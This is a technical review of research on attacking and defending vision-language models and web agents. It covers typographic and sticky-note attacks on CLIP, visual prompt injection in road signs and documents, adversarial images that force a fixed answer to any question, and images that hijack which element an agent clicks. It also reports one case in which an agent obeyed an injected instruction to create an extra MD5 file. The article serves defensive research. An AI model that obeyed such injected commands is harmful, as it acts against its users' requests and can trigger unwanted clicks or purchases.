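Here *a* is the attention weight that the summary token gives to patch *j* of picture *x* in head *h*. Suppose the summary token gives 0.5 to itself, 0.4 to the patches with text and 0.1 to the other patches. The head then scores 0.8. It would also score 0.8 if the summary token gave 0.98 to itself, 0.016 to the patches with text and 0.004 to the rest, although the head would then gather almost nothing from the image. A high score therefore only makes a head a candidate.

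They then switched heads off one by one in ranked order, keeping a head off only if this improved accuracy on the pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures would have dropped by a full point, or after ten heads in a row didn't help. Switching a head off means zeroing what it adds to the summary token, but not what it adds to the patch tokens.

A further test changed only the attention in the selected heads. In these heads, the summary token's attention to itself works as an attention sink, which takes up the weight when the image contains no text. The researchers set this weight by hand and rescaled the rest. Raising it made CLIP less likely to choose the printed word, and lowering it made the attack stronger. This is good evidence that the word reaches the summary token through these heads' attention to the image.

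### What switching the heads off gains and costs

The table gives accuracy in percent for five sizes of CLIP. The "attacked" columns use ImageNet pictures with misleading words. The last two columns give accuracy on a different test, in which CLIP has to choose which word from a short list appears in a picture.

| Model | Heads switched off | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred | Word reading, before | Word reading, heads off |
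|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Accuracy also improved on pictures with real sticky notes, which the team hadn't used to choose the heads. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 such pictures, it rose by 12 to 17 points. On clean ImageNet pictures, accuracy changed by less than a point in every model.

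The same procedure helped a CLIP model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, misleading labels cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

Blurring the text beats the more elaborate method of turning off attention heads in every row of the table. For this comparison, a text detector found the words and a program blurred them before CLIP received the picture. Blurring has to run on every image, whereas the heads stay off with no further computation. But someone who only wants protection, and can run a text detector, has little reason to turn off heads instead.

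Hufe and colleagues say they couldn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence, because no one can compute gradients through the choice of a word. But an attacker can adapt without gradients by trying many words, fonts and positions and keeping whatever works, as later studies of written commands do.

### Locating the heads without labelled attacks

Dyslexify needs pictures labelled by category to choose which heads to turn off. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,280 unlabelled pictures instead. It inserts text at known positions in them and measures how much the text contributes to each head's output, rather than how much attention the text gets.

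A head's output is a vector, and one direction in it may represent something about writing. Since nobody knows which direction, they try many random ones. For a direction *u*, let *V* be the strength of *u* in a patch's value vector and *F* its strength in the head's whole output. The effect of raising the patch's attention score *s* is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(V_j - F)$$

where α is the patch's attention weight. In an invented example, a head gives 0.3 of its weight to a patch of text with *V* = 2 and 0.7 to a patch of wall with *V* = 0. The output *F* is 0.6. The text patch gets 0.3 × (2 − 0.6) = 0.42 and the wall gets −0.42, which the method discards because it counts only positive effects. The text gets all the credit even though the wall receives more attention. The head's score is the text's share of the credit, averaged over directions and pictures, and the method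 switches off heads that score unusually high for their layer. The whole search takes less than a minute on one processor.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the same team's other paper on the subject, replaces the random directions with a trained dictionary, a small network that splits each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature gets a clarity score, which is the average similarity between CLIP's vectors for the pictures that activate it. The score is high for a "cat" feature, because those pictures all show cats and resemble one another, but it can be low for a feature that detects a printed brand name, because the pictures may have nothing else in common. Heads with many low-clarity features are therefore likely to be the ones that process written words, and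 the method finds them without category labels or inserted text.

The table compares the methods' results, averaged over the five CLIP models. RTA-100 and PAINT both use real sticky notes, and PAINT has about a hundred pictures.

| Defence | RTA-100 (%) | PAINT (%) | Clean ImageNet-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 55.1 | 81.5 |
| Dyslexify, original results | 68.5 | 72.2 | 81.0 |
| Random directions | 71.7 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
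| Dictionary, clarity score | 69.9 | 70.9 | 80.5 |
| Dictionary, text's share of credit | 70.8 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
| Dictionary, clarity score and gate | 67.7 | 68.4 | 81.4 |

The newer methods improve on Dyslexify by a few points at most on these sets, and the dictionary does no better than random directions, which need no training. Both papers report larger gains on a third set, but it has only 180 pictures, and their scores for CLIP with no defence on that set differ by almost six points.

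The last row adds a gate. The program measures the size of each selected head's contribution to the summary token, and switches the head off only when that size is unusually large compared with its size on pictures without text. In the largest model, this reduced the loss on clean pictures from 2.9 points to 0.4. The gate needs some labelled attacks, because the team chose its threshold by accuracy on pictures with misleading words.

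None of these methods takes the user's question into account. The gate responds to text in the picture, so a street sign should trigger it whether the user asks about the sign or the dog beside it.

They have also done little for full VLMs so far. The team that used random directions switched off the heads it found in the image encoders of seven VLMs and tested them on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by between 0.0 and 1.7 points, a gain the paper's abstract calls substantial. Hufe and colleagues had warned of this problem. In CLIP, everything has to pass through the summary token, but a VLM's language model receives the patch tokens directly. The patches that show the letters presumably already carry the word before the late layers where the team looked for heads.

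### Changing the words instead of the model

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, leave the model alone and edit the picture. They first tested what makes the words harmful, on 600 attacked pictures with two VLMs. The models answered 57.1% of questions correctly with the misleading text in place. Changing the text's appearance, for example by blurring it slightly or rotating it, raised this to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean pictures. (The blur in this test left the words legible, unlike the heavy blur that protected CLIP.)

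The effect of the new words depended mostly on whether they were relevant to the question. If the question is about the colour of a cloth, the name of another colour still biases the answer towards that colour. A word unrelated to colour does little harm, whether or not it fits the rest of the scene.

QuISE uses this result in two steps. First, the VLM picks out the text that could affect the answer to the current question. A program then makes two copies of the picture and replaces that text with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise, QuISE keeps the model's answer for the original picture.

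Suppose a brown dog stands next to a sign that reads "black", and the user asks for the dog's colour. If the sign is changed to "theory" in one copy of the image and "quota" in the other, the model should answer "brown" both times, so QuISE returns "brown". If the user instead asks what the sign says, the answers for the two copies are "theory" and "quota". Because these differ, QuISE keeps the answer for the original image, "black".

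Across three benchmarks, QuISE raised accuracy from 46.8% to 78.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 72.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model. On the four VLMs tested, it corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused and introduced errors in about 1% or less of the answers that were right despite the attack.

Over half of these trials come from one benchmark, in which a VLM wrote misleading text to suit each picture. Without any defence, GPT-4.1-mini was right 99.1% of the time on photographs of real handwritten labels, but only 54.8% of the time on the model-written text. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 89.7% to 17.1%. Newer models largely resist one-word sticky notes, at least in these tests, but they are still vulnerable to the attack in general.

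### When the user wants the text read

The harm rate of about 1% excludes questions about the text itself. Lu and colleagues tested those separately, on 1,000 questions about writing in unaltered photographs, and Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE kept only 80.5% of its usual score. The disagreement rule evidently misses some cases. It could fail, for example, when a question depends on the text without asking for it, such as whether a shop is a bakery. If both copies have lost the word "bakery", the model may answer "no" twice, and QuISE would accept the error.

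Other settings involve a similar tradeoff between protecting the model from the attack and preserving its ability to read. With a single edited copy and no check for agreement, the model kept 40.5% of its reading score. Requiring three copies to agree raised this to 83.2%, but corrected slightly fewer of the errors the attack caused. Deleting the selected text protected the models a little better than replacing it, but preserved much less of their reading ability.

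QuISE makes a new decision for each question, so it still loses less than Dyslexify, which cut the smallest CLIP model's word-reading score by more than half. No rule of this kind can help when the false words are the ones the user needs to read, as with a forged price tag.

### From labels to commands

In visual prompt injection, a model follows an instruction written in an image, such as on a web page or a road sign, instead of the user's request. The instruction replaces the user's question, whereas a label suggests a wrong answer to it. The instruction doesn't have to resemble the target or be near it.

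Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to vehicles and drones in *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Their attack places a sign with a short instruction in the camera's view and uses a second model to search for effective wording. They tested it on VLM-based systems for emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and separately on a real robotic vehicle.

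Tests on simulated or recorded scenes show whether a legible sign can change the model's decision, but only the physical test shows whether a printed sign still does so in front of a real camera.

### Reading a command without obeying it

A model has to read a command to follow it, but it can also read a command without following it. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) separated reading from following by giving six VLMs pairs of instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. One instruction came as ordinary text and the other as writing in an image.

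When only one instruction was present, whether in the text or in the image, the models followed it almost every time. When both were present, all six models followed the text instruction more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often as the one in the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. With 420 trials per model, Kimi-K2.6 followed the image instruction only about once.

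The team turned this preference into a defence called Pictionary. Before a model receives a document, an email or a web page from an untrusted source, a program converts the text into a plain black-on-white image. In one test, the models had to answer questions about a document that also contained a command to call a tool. The command succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 75.0% of cases when the document was text, but never when it was an image. The model still answered all the questions about the document correctly from the image, so it must have read the image and ignored the command.

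The benefit was smaller against stronger attackers. Zhang and colleagues pooled attacks from two automated searches and 144 hours of work by human experts, and counted a case as a success if any pooled attack worked. The table gives the results for an agent that handles banking tasks.

| Model | Attack succeeds as text (%) | Attack succeeds as image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
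| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

Attacks through the weaker channel evidently still work against some models. The defence can also reduce performance when exact characters matter. In a software repair test, it left Kimi-K2.6's success rate unchanged but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 10 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 9, since one misread character can ruin an edit.

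Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, mostly with written examples. This stage raised the share of injected text commands that Qwen3.5-9B followed from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised the share for the same commands presented as images only from 0.0% to 4.8%. Instruction tuning can't be the whole cause, because InternVL3.5-38B, the largest of the four models compared, already followed 50.0% of the text commands and 2.4% of the image commands before instruction tuning.

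The preference is also easy to weaken, which is more worrying for the defence. When the team trained three models on harmless instructions presented as images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train models to work from screenshots may weaken the preference by accident.

These experiments measured behaviour, not attention, so they can't show whether a model that ignores a command attends to it less or attends to it but doesn't treat it as an instruction. Hufe and colleagues measured and changed attention in CLIP, but CLIP doesn't take instructions. For a VLM, an attention map that is bright on a written command would therefore be a poor warning sign, because a model summarizing the document has to read that line too.

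### Training a model to ignore injected commands

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to ignore commands from untrusted sources. It marks every input as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as a web page. Each training example contains a request, untrusted text with an injected command, a good response that answers the request, and a bad response that carries out the command.

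An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, used the same kind of examples. Its training makes the good response more likely and the bad one less likely, relative to what the original model would do with the same input. But the original model often obeys the command, so this comparison sets a low standard. SecPO compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on the *clean* input, without the command:

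$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The good response is *y_w* and the bad one is *y_l*. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1.

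In a hypothetical example, the original model gives the good response a probability of 0.1 and the bad one 0.8 when the command is present, and 0.6 and 0.001 when it is absent. Partway through training, the new model gives 0.5 and 0.05 with the command present. The older method compares these figures with 0.1 and 0.8, which shows a great improvement, so it makes smaller updates. SecPO compares them with 0.6 and 0.001, which shows that the bad response is still fifty times too likely, so its update on this example is about one and a half times as strong as the older method's.

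The team also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, one model proposed commands, another judged how well they worked, and the team added the best of 240 attempts to the training data. They ran this search against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reused the examples to train Qwen3.6-27B.

All of this training used text. Chen and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-27B against an attack that writes commands on an image and revises them over up to 1,600 attempts. Against the undefended model, the attack extracted private information in 100% of cases, triggered a harmful tool call in a simulated setting in 96%, and succeeded in OpenClaw, an agent program, in 80%. With Meta-SecAlign, the rates were 100%, 77% and 92%, in the same order. With SecPO, all three were 0%. The model could still read text in images, scoring 95.2% on questions about scanned documents, down from 96.0%.

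This is consistent with the finding that commands work better as text than as words in an image. Zhang and colleagues compared the same words in both forms, whereas this attack tailored its words to the image and had many attempts. Its results against the undefended Qwen model show how effective repeated attempts can be even through images, the weaker channel. The training may have transferred because it taught the model to distrust a source regardless of the form its content takes, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

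The 0% result covers only one attack method and three goals, so it doesn't prove the model is immune. A strong search for text commands still succeeded against the trained model in 8.8% of cases on an agent benchmark, down from 81.3% without the defence. The successful commands were often disguised as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a project's instructions stated that the tests would pass only if the agent created an extra file that used MD5, a weak hash function (a way of computing a short fingerprint of data). The agent created the file and also finished the user's task.

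### Signs that a machine should obey

Neither defence solves the problem that *CHAI* raises. Pictionary moves text into an image, but a road sign is already in the image. SecPO requires knowing which inputs to trust, and a car's camera captures real and planted signs in the same image.

A car can't safely ignore every written command either, because it has to obey stop signs. It would need to follow instructions in the scene that serve the journey its user asked for and reject the others. Chen and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably get a model to follow instructions in untrusted data only when they are consistent with the trusted request. A false "road closed" sign would be hard to handle even for a car that met this standard, because taking a detour is consistent with almost any journey.

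## One altered image that overrides any question

An attacker who has a model's weights can also force a chosen answer without putting legible words in the image. They calculate an adversarial perturbation, which is a set of pixel changes too small to notice. This usually works for the question the attacker had in mind, but often fails when the user asks something else. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies why, and presents an attack that keeps working when the question changes.

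### Why a new question breaks the attack

A standard attack starts with a picture, a question and a target answer, and adjusts the pixels step by step to make that answer more likely. In one example, the picture showed a cigarette packet, the question was what warning was on it, and the target was "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." Given the altered picture, the model gave this refusal in response to the original question but to only one of three rewordings. When asked about a child's facial expression, it described a curious child who wasn't in the picture.

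The altered image tokens are the same for every question, but the model also uses the question's tokens, which change, to choose each word of the answer. Suppose the image adds 3 to the score of "Sorry" relative to the next most likely word, and the original question subtracts 1. "Sorry" leads by 2, so the model writes it. If a new question subtracts 4, "Sorry" trails by 1 and the model answers normally. If the model gave the text half as much attention, the new question would subtract only 2, and "Sorry" would still lead by 1.

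Wang and colleagues express this idea as a bound. If Δ is the target word's lead, replacing question *q* with *q′* changes it by at most

$$|\Delta(q') - \Delta(q)| \le C \sum_{j\in \text{text}} \alpha_j$$

where *C* is a constant and α is the attention weight on each text token. The derivation assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to small changes. It also doesn't show that the weight on the text stays low when the question changes.

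They therefore looked at the attention weights in InternVL-2.5. During the standard attack, a few heads in the middle layers shifted their attention from the text to the image, while most heads hardly changed. When the altered picture still worked with a new question, these heads kept attending to the image. When it failed, much of their attention returned to the text. The evidence is a handful of plotted examples, and they did not measure the correlation over many questions.

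### Rewarding attention to the image

Attention Hijacking adds a second goal to the standard attack. For each word of the target answer, it compares the average attention weight on an image token with the average on a text token, in many heads across all layers. If a head's image average is below a set multiple of its text average, a penalty pushes the pixels towards a higher ratio. Heads that reach the multiple incur no penalty.

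The averages are per token, so the requirement is stricter than it sounds. If a picture has 500 tokens and a question has 20, equal averages already give the picture 25 times as much attention as the question in total.

The team tested the attack on four open models with five target answers, from "None." to a 17-word refusal. An attempt succeeded only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. The unrelated questions were about other pictures. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

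| Model | Same question, standard | Same question, hijacking | Reworded, standard | Reworded, hijacking | Unrelated, standard | Unrelated, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 92.8 | 97.8 | 34.1 | 97.1 | 3.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8 | 88.0 | 12.2 | 79.0 | 1.6 | 66.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2 | 98.0 | 52.0 | 86.0 | 23.8 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 96.4 | 98.0 | 83.1 | 89.0 | 29.6 | 64.5 |

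The comparison is clearest on InternVL-2.5, because both attacks nearly always worked on the original question. On Qwen2.5-VL, the standard attack often failed even on the original question, so its 1.6% partly reflects a weak attack. VMA, a stronger earlier attack, succeeded on 85.6% of the original questions for Qwen2.5-VL but on only 0.3% of unrelated ones, so changing the question does hinder attacks on that model too.

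Users are more likely to ask a different question about the same picture than one unrelated to it, so the team tested yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. The target answer was "No, there is nothing in the image". On five new questions per picture, the hijacked images led to a wrong answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 39.6% for the standard attack and 22% for unaltered pictures.

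### Access to the model

The attacker needs full access to the model, because the calculation uses its weights and internal attention. Wang and colleagues tested images made on InternVL-2.5 against the other three models, and the attack transferred poorly, as did all the attacks they compared it with. They suggest this is because models differ too much in their encoders and in how their heads divide attention. So the demonstrated risk is mainly to people who use models with published weights.

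Attackers who can only submit inputs can instead put a written command in the image. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that this kind of black-box attack had success rates of 47% on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro without a defence.

Within one model, hijacked images remain fairly effective after common image edits. When the target was a single refusal, the attack on InternVL-2.5 succeeded 99.6% of the time on unrelated questions. The success rate fell to 62.0% after JPEG compression and to between 70% and 74% after added noise, rotation or cropping. When pixel changes were limited to a quarter of the usual size, the attack succeeded 73.6% of the time.

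### Whether the attention shift causes the success

When Wang and colleagues removed only the attention penalty from their method, success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0%, though it stayed at 100% on the original question. Their method also uses a few rewordings of the question to compute the image, but these explain little of the gain. Without them, the attack still succeeded 96.0% of the time, and adding them to the standard attack raised its success only from 1.2% to 12.2%. Aiming for attention to the image therefore produces images that work across questions.

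This doesn't prove that a finished image works because of the attention shift. The penalty changes the pixels, and those changes may affect the model in other ways besides shifting its attention. One alternative penalty pushed the model to spread all of its attention evenly over the image and leave none for the text. If reducing attention to the text were enough, this should have worked well, but it succeeded on only 20.0% of unrelated questions. On reworded questions, it succeeded 70.6% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the same method with no attention penalty.

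That result may have occurred because an even spread takes attention away from the few image tokens that matter most to the attack, or because the calculation never achieved an even spread. The comparison includes only success rates, not how far each penalty moved attention, so it isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A more direct test would keep the altered image but restore the heads' normal attention weights while the model answers. If the normal answer came back, the attention shift would be necessary for the override. Wang and colleagues didn't run this test, but Gandikota and colleagues did something similar in the letter-strip experiments when they held the gaze heads' queries fixed.

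They tested the reverse attack, also studied in *GhostPrompt* (2026), in which a computed prompt forces the same answer for any picture. The standard method succeeded on 91.0% of unrelated pictures, and rewarding attention to the text raised this to 98.0%. An attack therefore doesn't always need a special attention penalty to carry over to new inputs.

### Hiding one region of a picture

*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) manipulates attention to protect privacy. The method alters a photograph so that a model overlooks a region its owner wants to hide but can still describe the rest. Unlike Attention Hijacking, which shifts attention from the question to the whole image, VIP only reduces attention to one part of the image.

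VIP changes the pixels to reduce the attention that all patches in the image encoder give to the private region. It also shrinks the region's value vectors, so any remaining attention picks up little information from it. VIP calculates these changes using only the encoder, without needing a question.

The team tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a box around the main object. All the models had detected these objects beforehand. The team then asked each model whether the object was in the picture. The table gives the percentage of objects that each model still detected.

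| Model | Attention reduced | Values reduced | Both reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.0 | 58.3 | 1.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 28.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

Reducing attention added almost nothing in InstructBLIP once the values were small, but it accounted for most of the effect in LLaVA-1.5. However, the team altered only the first layer of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, compared with 24 layers in the other two models. How much an attack depends on attention weights thus varies with the model and the layers involved.

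Brachemi Meftah and colleagues set no limit on the pixel changes in the main test of the protection, and the changes are visible in plain areas such as sky. With a limit slightly looser than the one in the hijacking experiments, BLIP-2 still detected 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%.

The claim that the rest of the picture keeps its meaning is also hard to judge. The hidden boxes covered over 60% of the image on average, so the captions were bound to change. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the similarity between captions before and after was about 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.3 for the other two models. A small private detail in a large scene would be a better test. The team also didn't check whether a picture protected against one model is protected against another. This matters because people who post photographs can't know which models will process them.

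*Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) protects a picture against certain questions instead of hiding a region. The perturbation pushes the model towards "Unknown" when the question asks for private information, such as someone's age, and towards its usual answer when the question is harmless. BLIP-2 answered "Unknown" to 93.0% of the private questions and gave nearly its original answer to 92.4% of the harmless ones. An earlier method that doesn't distinguish between questions blocked 93.8% of the private ones but preserved only 43.1% of the answers to harmless ones.

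BLIP-2 gives its language model the same image tokens for every question, so the different outcomes must come from how the language model uses those tokens when it processes the question. Like Attention Hijacking, this protection transfers poorly to other models. On LLaVA-1.5, only 10.4% of the answers to private questions changed.

### AVERT: removing unusual content from the image tokens

A defence against forced answers has to remove the attacker's content while keeping what the user needs from the picture. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize and Neutralize* that masking certain short stretches of an attacked image's tokens stops the attack, while masking most other stretches doesn't affect it. Their defence, gradient token masking (GTM), blanks out the small share of image tokens that most influence the output, but those tokens may also contain the detail the user asked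 about.

*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead removes part of the content of every image token, but only when the answer seems to depend on that content. Unlike SecPO, it doesn't retrain the model.

To decide what to remove, AVERT compares each attention head's outputs on the current input with its outputs on 273 clean images. It looks for directions *u* in which the current outputs are unusually large:

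$$\lambda(u) = \frac{u^\top C\,u}{u^\top B\,u}$$

The top of the fraction is the average squared size of the current outputs along *u*, and the bottom is essentially the same average for clean images. If the averages are 10 and 0.5, the ratio is 20. AVERT keeps the directions with the highest ratios and adds one that captures how far the average output has shifted. It then removes these directions from the value vector *v* of every image token:

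$$v \leftarrow v - WW^\top v$$

The columns of *W* are the chosen directions, written as perpendicular vectors of length one. For example, in two dimensions, a token with value (3, 4) keeps (3, 0) if the unusual direction is the second axis. The attacker's content is then missing from the value, however much attention the token receives. The values of text tokens don't change.

To check that the values matter, Nguyen and colleagues first compared attacked images with their clean originals and removed a single direction, the average change across all image tokens. This stopped 90% of successful attacks made for one question and 54% of those made for many questions, while removing a random direction stopped 8%. The attacks evidently depend on the altered values, whatever happens to attention. The lower figure for many-question attacks suggests that they rely more on changes that differ between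 tokens, which fits the finding that short stretches of tokens matter most.

Removing unusual directions from every image would also damage ordinary answers, especially about writing. AVERT therefore lets the model answer normally, then runs two tests on the answer:

- It removes the directions and measures how far the answer's probability falls, using the three tokens that lose the most.
- It replaces the user's question with unrelated ones, such as "What is 17 plus 25?", and checks whether the answer stays unusually likely.

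If either test exceeds its threshold, the model answers again with the directions removed. Otherwise the user gets the original answer. In one example, an altered street scene made Qwen2-VL describe two zebras when asked to classify the picture. Removing the directions cut the probability of the most affected tokens by a factor of about 370 on average, ten times the threshold. The zebra sentence also stayed likely when the model was asked the unrelated questions. When it answered again with the directions removed, the model classified the picture as a street scene.

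### Attacks stopped and abilities kept

Nguyen and colleagues tested AVERT against four kinds of attack, which made the model output fixed sentences, leak the user's question, add links to otherwise normal answers, or trigger commands such as deleting all e-mails. They did not test attacks that steer a computer agent's clicks. The table compares AVERT with GTM and with DiffPure, which redraws every picture with an image generator. "Kept" is each model's score with the defence as a percentage of its score without it, averaged over 13 tests on clean images.

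| Model | Attack success, no defence (%) | DiffPure: success / kept (%) | GTM: success / kept (%) | AVERT: success / kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.1 | 0.0 / 68.5 | 1.8 / 90.4 | 0.6 / 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.1 | 0.0 / 67.5 | 0.6 / 91.2 | 0.2 / 98.0 |
| LLaVA-Llama-2-13B | 90.1 | 0.0 / 89.3 | 0.1 / 80.3 | 0.1 / 96.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 87.8 | 0.0 / 69.1 | 0.1 / 95.4 | 0.3 / 98.5 |

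All three defences stop nearly every attack, so AVERT's advantage is that it preserves more of the model's normal performance. Some losses are larger than the averages, however. For example, Qwen2.5-VL's score on one text-reading test fell from 86.1 to 76.8. The LLaVA figures are also less reliable because this old model scores only 3% or 4% on several tests, so a tiny change in score is a large percentage change.

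Blocking the attacker's answer doesn't always restore the right one. AVERT gave users a suitable answer in 64.1% of successful attacks, about as often as GTM (63.2%) and less often than DiffPure (75.8%). Many of the failures came from questions about objects that weren't in the image. The repaired model answered "dachshund", for example, when asked the breed of the dog in a picture without one. AVERT also doubles the average time per answer, and it requires access to the model's internal values, so users of a closed model can't add it themselves.

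### Attackers who know the defence

The success rates of at most 0.6% apply to attackers who know the model but not the defence. On Qwen2-VL only, Nguyen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how AVERT works. Some of these attackers designed images to keep working after the removal. AVERT reduced their success rate from 84.4% to 25.8% for images meant to work with many questions, and from 75.0% to 22.9% for images made for one question.

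Other attackers also tried to avoid triggering AVERT's two tests. When they designed images to work on many questions, none worked, even on the undefended model. This supports the paper's argument that an attack strong enough to override any question can be detected. But when they designed each image for a single question, 8 of 48 worked without AVERT and 7 of 48 worked with it. Attacks designed to avoid the tests therefore rarely work, but AVERT does little to stop the ones that do.

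The defence's own developers designed the two strategies behind these figures, so a more determined attacker may do better. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Pictionary defence, point to earlier research in which strong attackers got past almost every prompt-injection defence by adapting to it.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test Attention Hijacking. AVERT's test with unrelated questions looks well suited to this attack, since a hijacked image is designed to make the same answer likely for any question. But AVERT would still have to find the right directions to remove, or the model could repeat the forced answer on its second try.

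## Computer agents that select the attacker's element

A computer agent is a program that lets a VLM operate a browser or a desktop. It acts directly on the model's output, so if the model locates the wrong button, the agent presses it. In a chat, by contrast, a sentence that an attacker forces the model to write does harm only if someone believes it.

### From a request to a click

Suppose a user tells an agent to press the checkout button on a shopping page that also has four kettles and a search box. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's process into four stages. First, the agent takes a screenshot and labels the elements it could click, with A to D for the kettles, E for the search box and F for the checkout button. The VLM receives the screenshot, the labelled list and the request, and replies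 with an explanation of its choice and the command "click F". Ordinary code then extracts the command and discards the explanation. Finally, the browser finds the element labelled F and clicks it.

Other agents do without the list, and their VLM writes the position itself. Some of them split the work between a planning model, which describes the element in words, and a grounding model, which turns the description into coordinates. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, studied models that write each coordinate one digit at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, three digits *d* give the horizontal position

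$$x = 100\,d_1 + 10\,d_2 + d_3$$

If the checkout button is at 850 and a kettle is at 250, a wrong first digit can move the click from the button to the kettle. A wrong last digit moves it by at most 9 units, so the click would probably still hit the button.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Confused Deputy* that a command to click at a pair of coordinates doesn't show what is being clicked without the screenshot. A rule about which commands an agent may use therefore can't catch the mistake, because a click on a kettle and a click on a checkout button are the same kind of command.

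### Why fooling the model may not produce a click

Suppose the seller of kettle D wants agents to choose it whenever someone asks for a cheap blue kettle. The seller could alter the product photo so that the model writes "click D". But the shop may re-sort the page before a customer's agent visits. If the seller's kettle is then labeled A, "click D" selects a rival's kettle. The altered photo might also fail to change the command and affect only the model's explanation, which the agent discards.

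Han and colleagues address both problems in their attack, WebMirage. While computing the altered picture, they repeatedly rebuild the page with different products in different positions, work out which label the attacker's item would get each time, and adjust the pixels to make the model write that label. They also trace the agent's code to find which words of the reply reach the browser, and try to change only those. This reduced the text they had to control from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 on average.

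To prepare the picture, the attacker needs the agent's code and the weights of its open model. They then control only the picture, as a seller controls a product photo. They can't change the page's code or text, the user's request or the agent, and they don't know the exact request in advance.

### How often the browser clicked

The tests covered 2,250 tasks, with 1,710 on 13 public websites such as Amazon, Walmart and Airbnb, and 540 in a sandbox shop. On the public sites, the team swapped in the altered picture inside its own browser, so the picture never reached the sites or their customers. The team used only tasks that the agent, when not under attack, completed by choosing an item other than the attacker's. An attack counted as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item.

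Han and colleagues report that WebMirage succeeded 91.9% of the time on average across four agent set-ups and six VLMs, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the strongest of three earlier attacks. Part of this gap arises because the team had to adapt the earlier attacks to a task they weren't designed for. EIA, for example, originally used written commands to make agents type private information into forms. When WebMirage aimed at the model's whole reply instead of the few words that matter, it still succeeded 70.4% of the time. Rebuilding the pages and labels therefore probably explains more of its advantage than tracing the code does.

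The team also measured the 91.9% on the same page arrangements it had used to compute the pictures. On new arrangements, success fell by 2 to 5 points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring, and by 5 to 8 points for home services such as babysitting. In a harder test on shopping pages, with new neighbouring products and three changes of position, success averaged 80.0%. The size of the picture mattered more, with success at 97.4% when the picture filled a tenth of the screenshot and 62.8% when it filled a fiftieth.

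Agents rarely recovered after clicking the wrong item. One agent, SeeAct, selected the attacker's item in 90.0% of tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Login pages, pop-ups and loading errors caused most of the difference.

However, the attack mostly changes which of several suitable items the agent chooses. When the altered item was visible but irrelevant to the request, agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. An agent asked to click the checkout button would therefore usually still click it.

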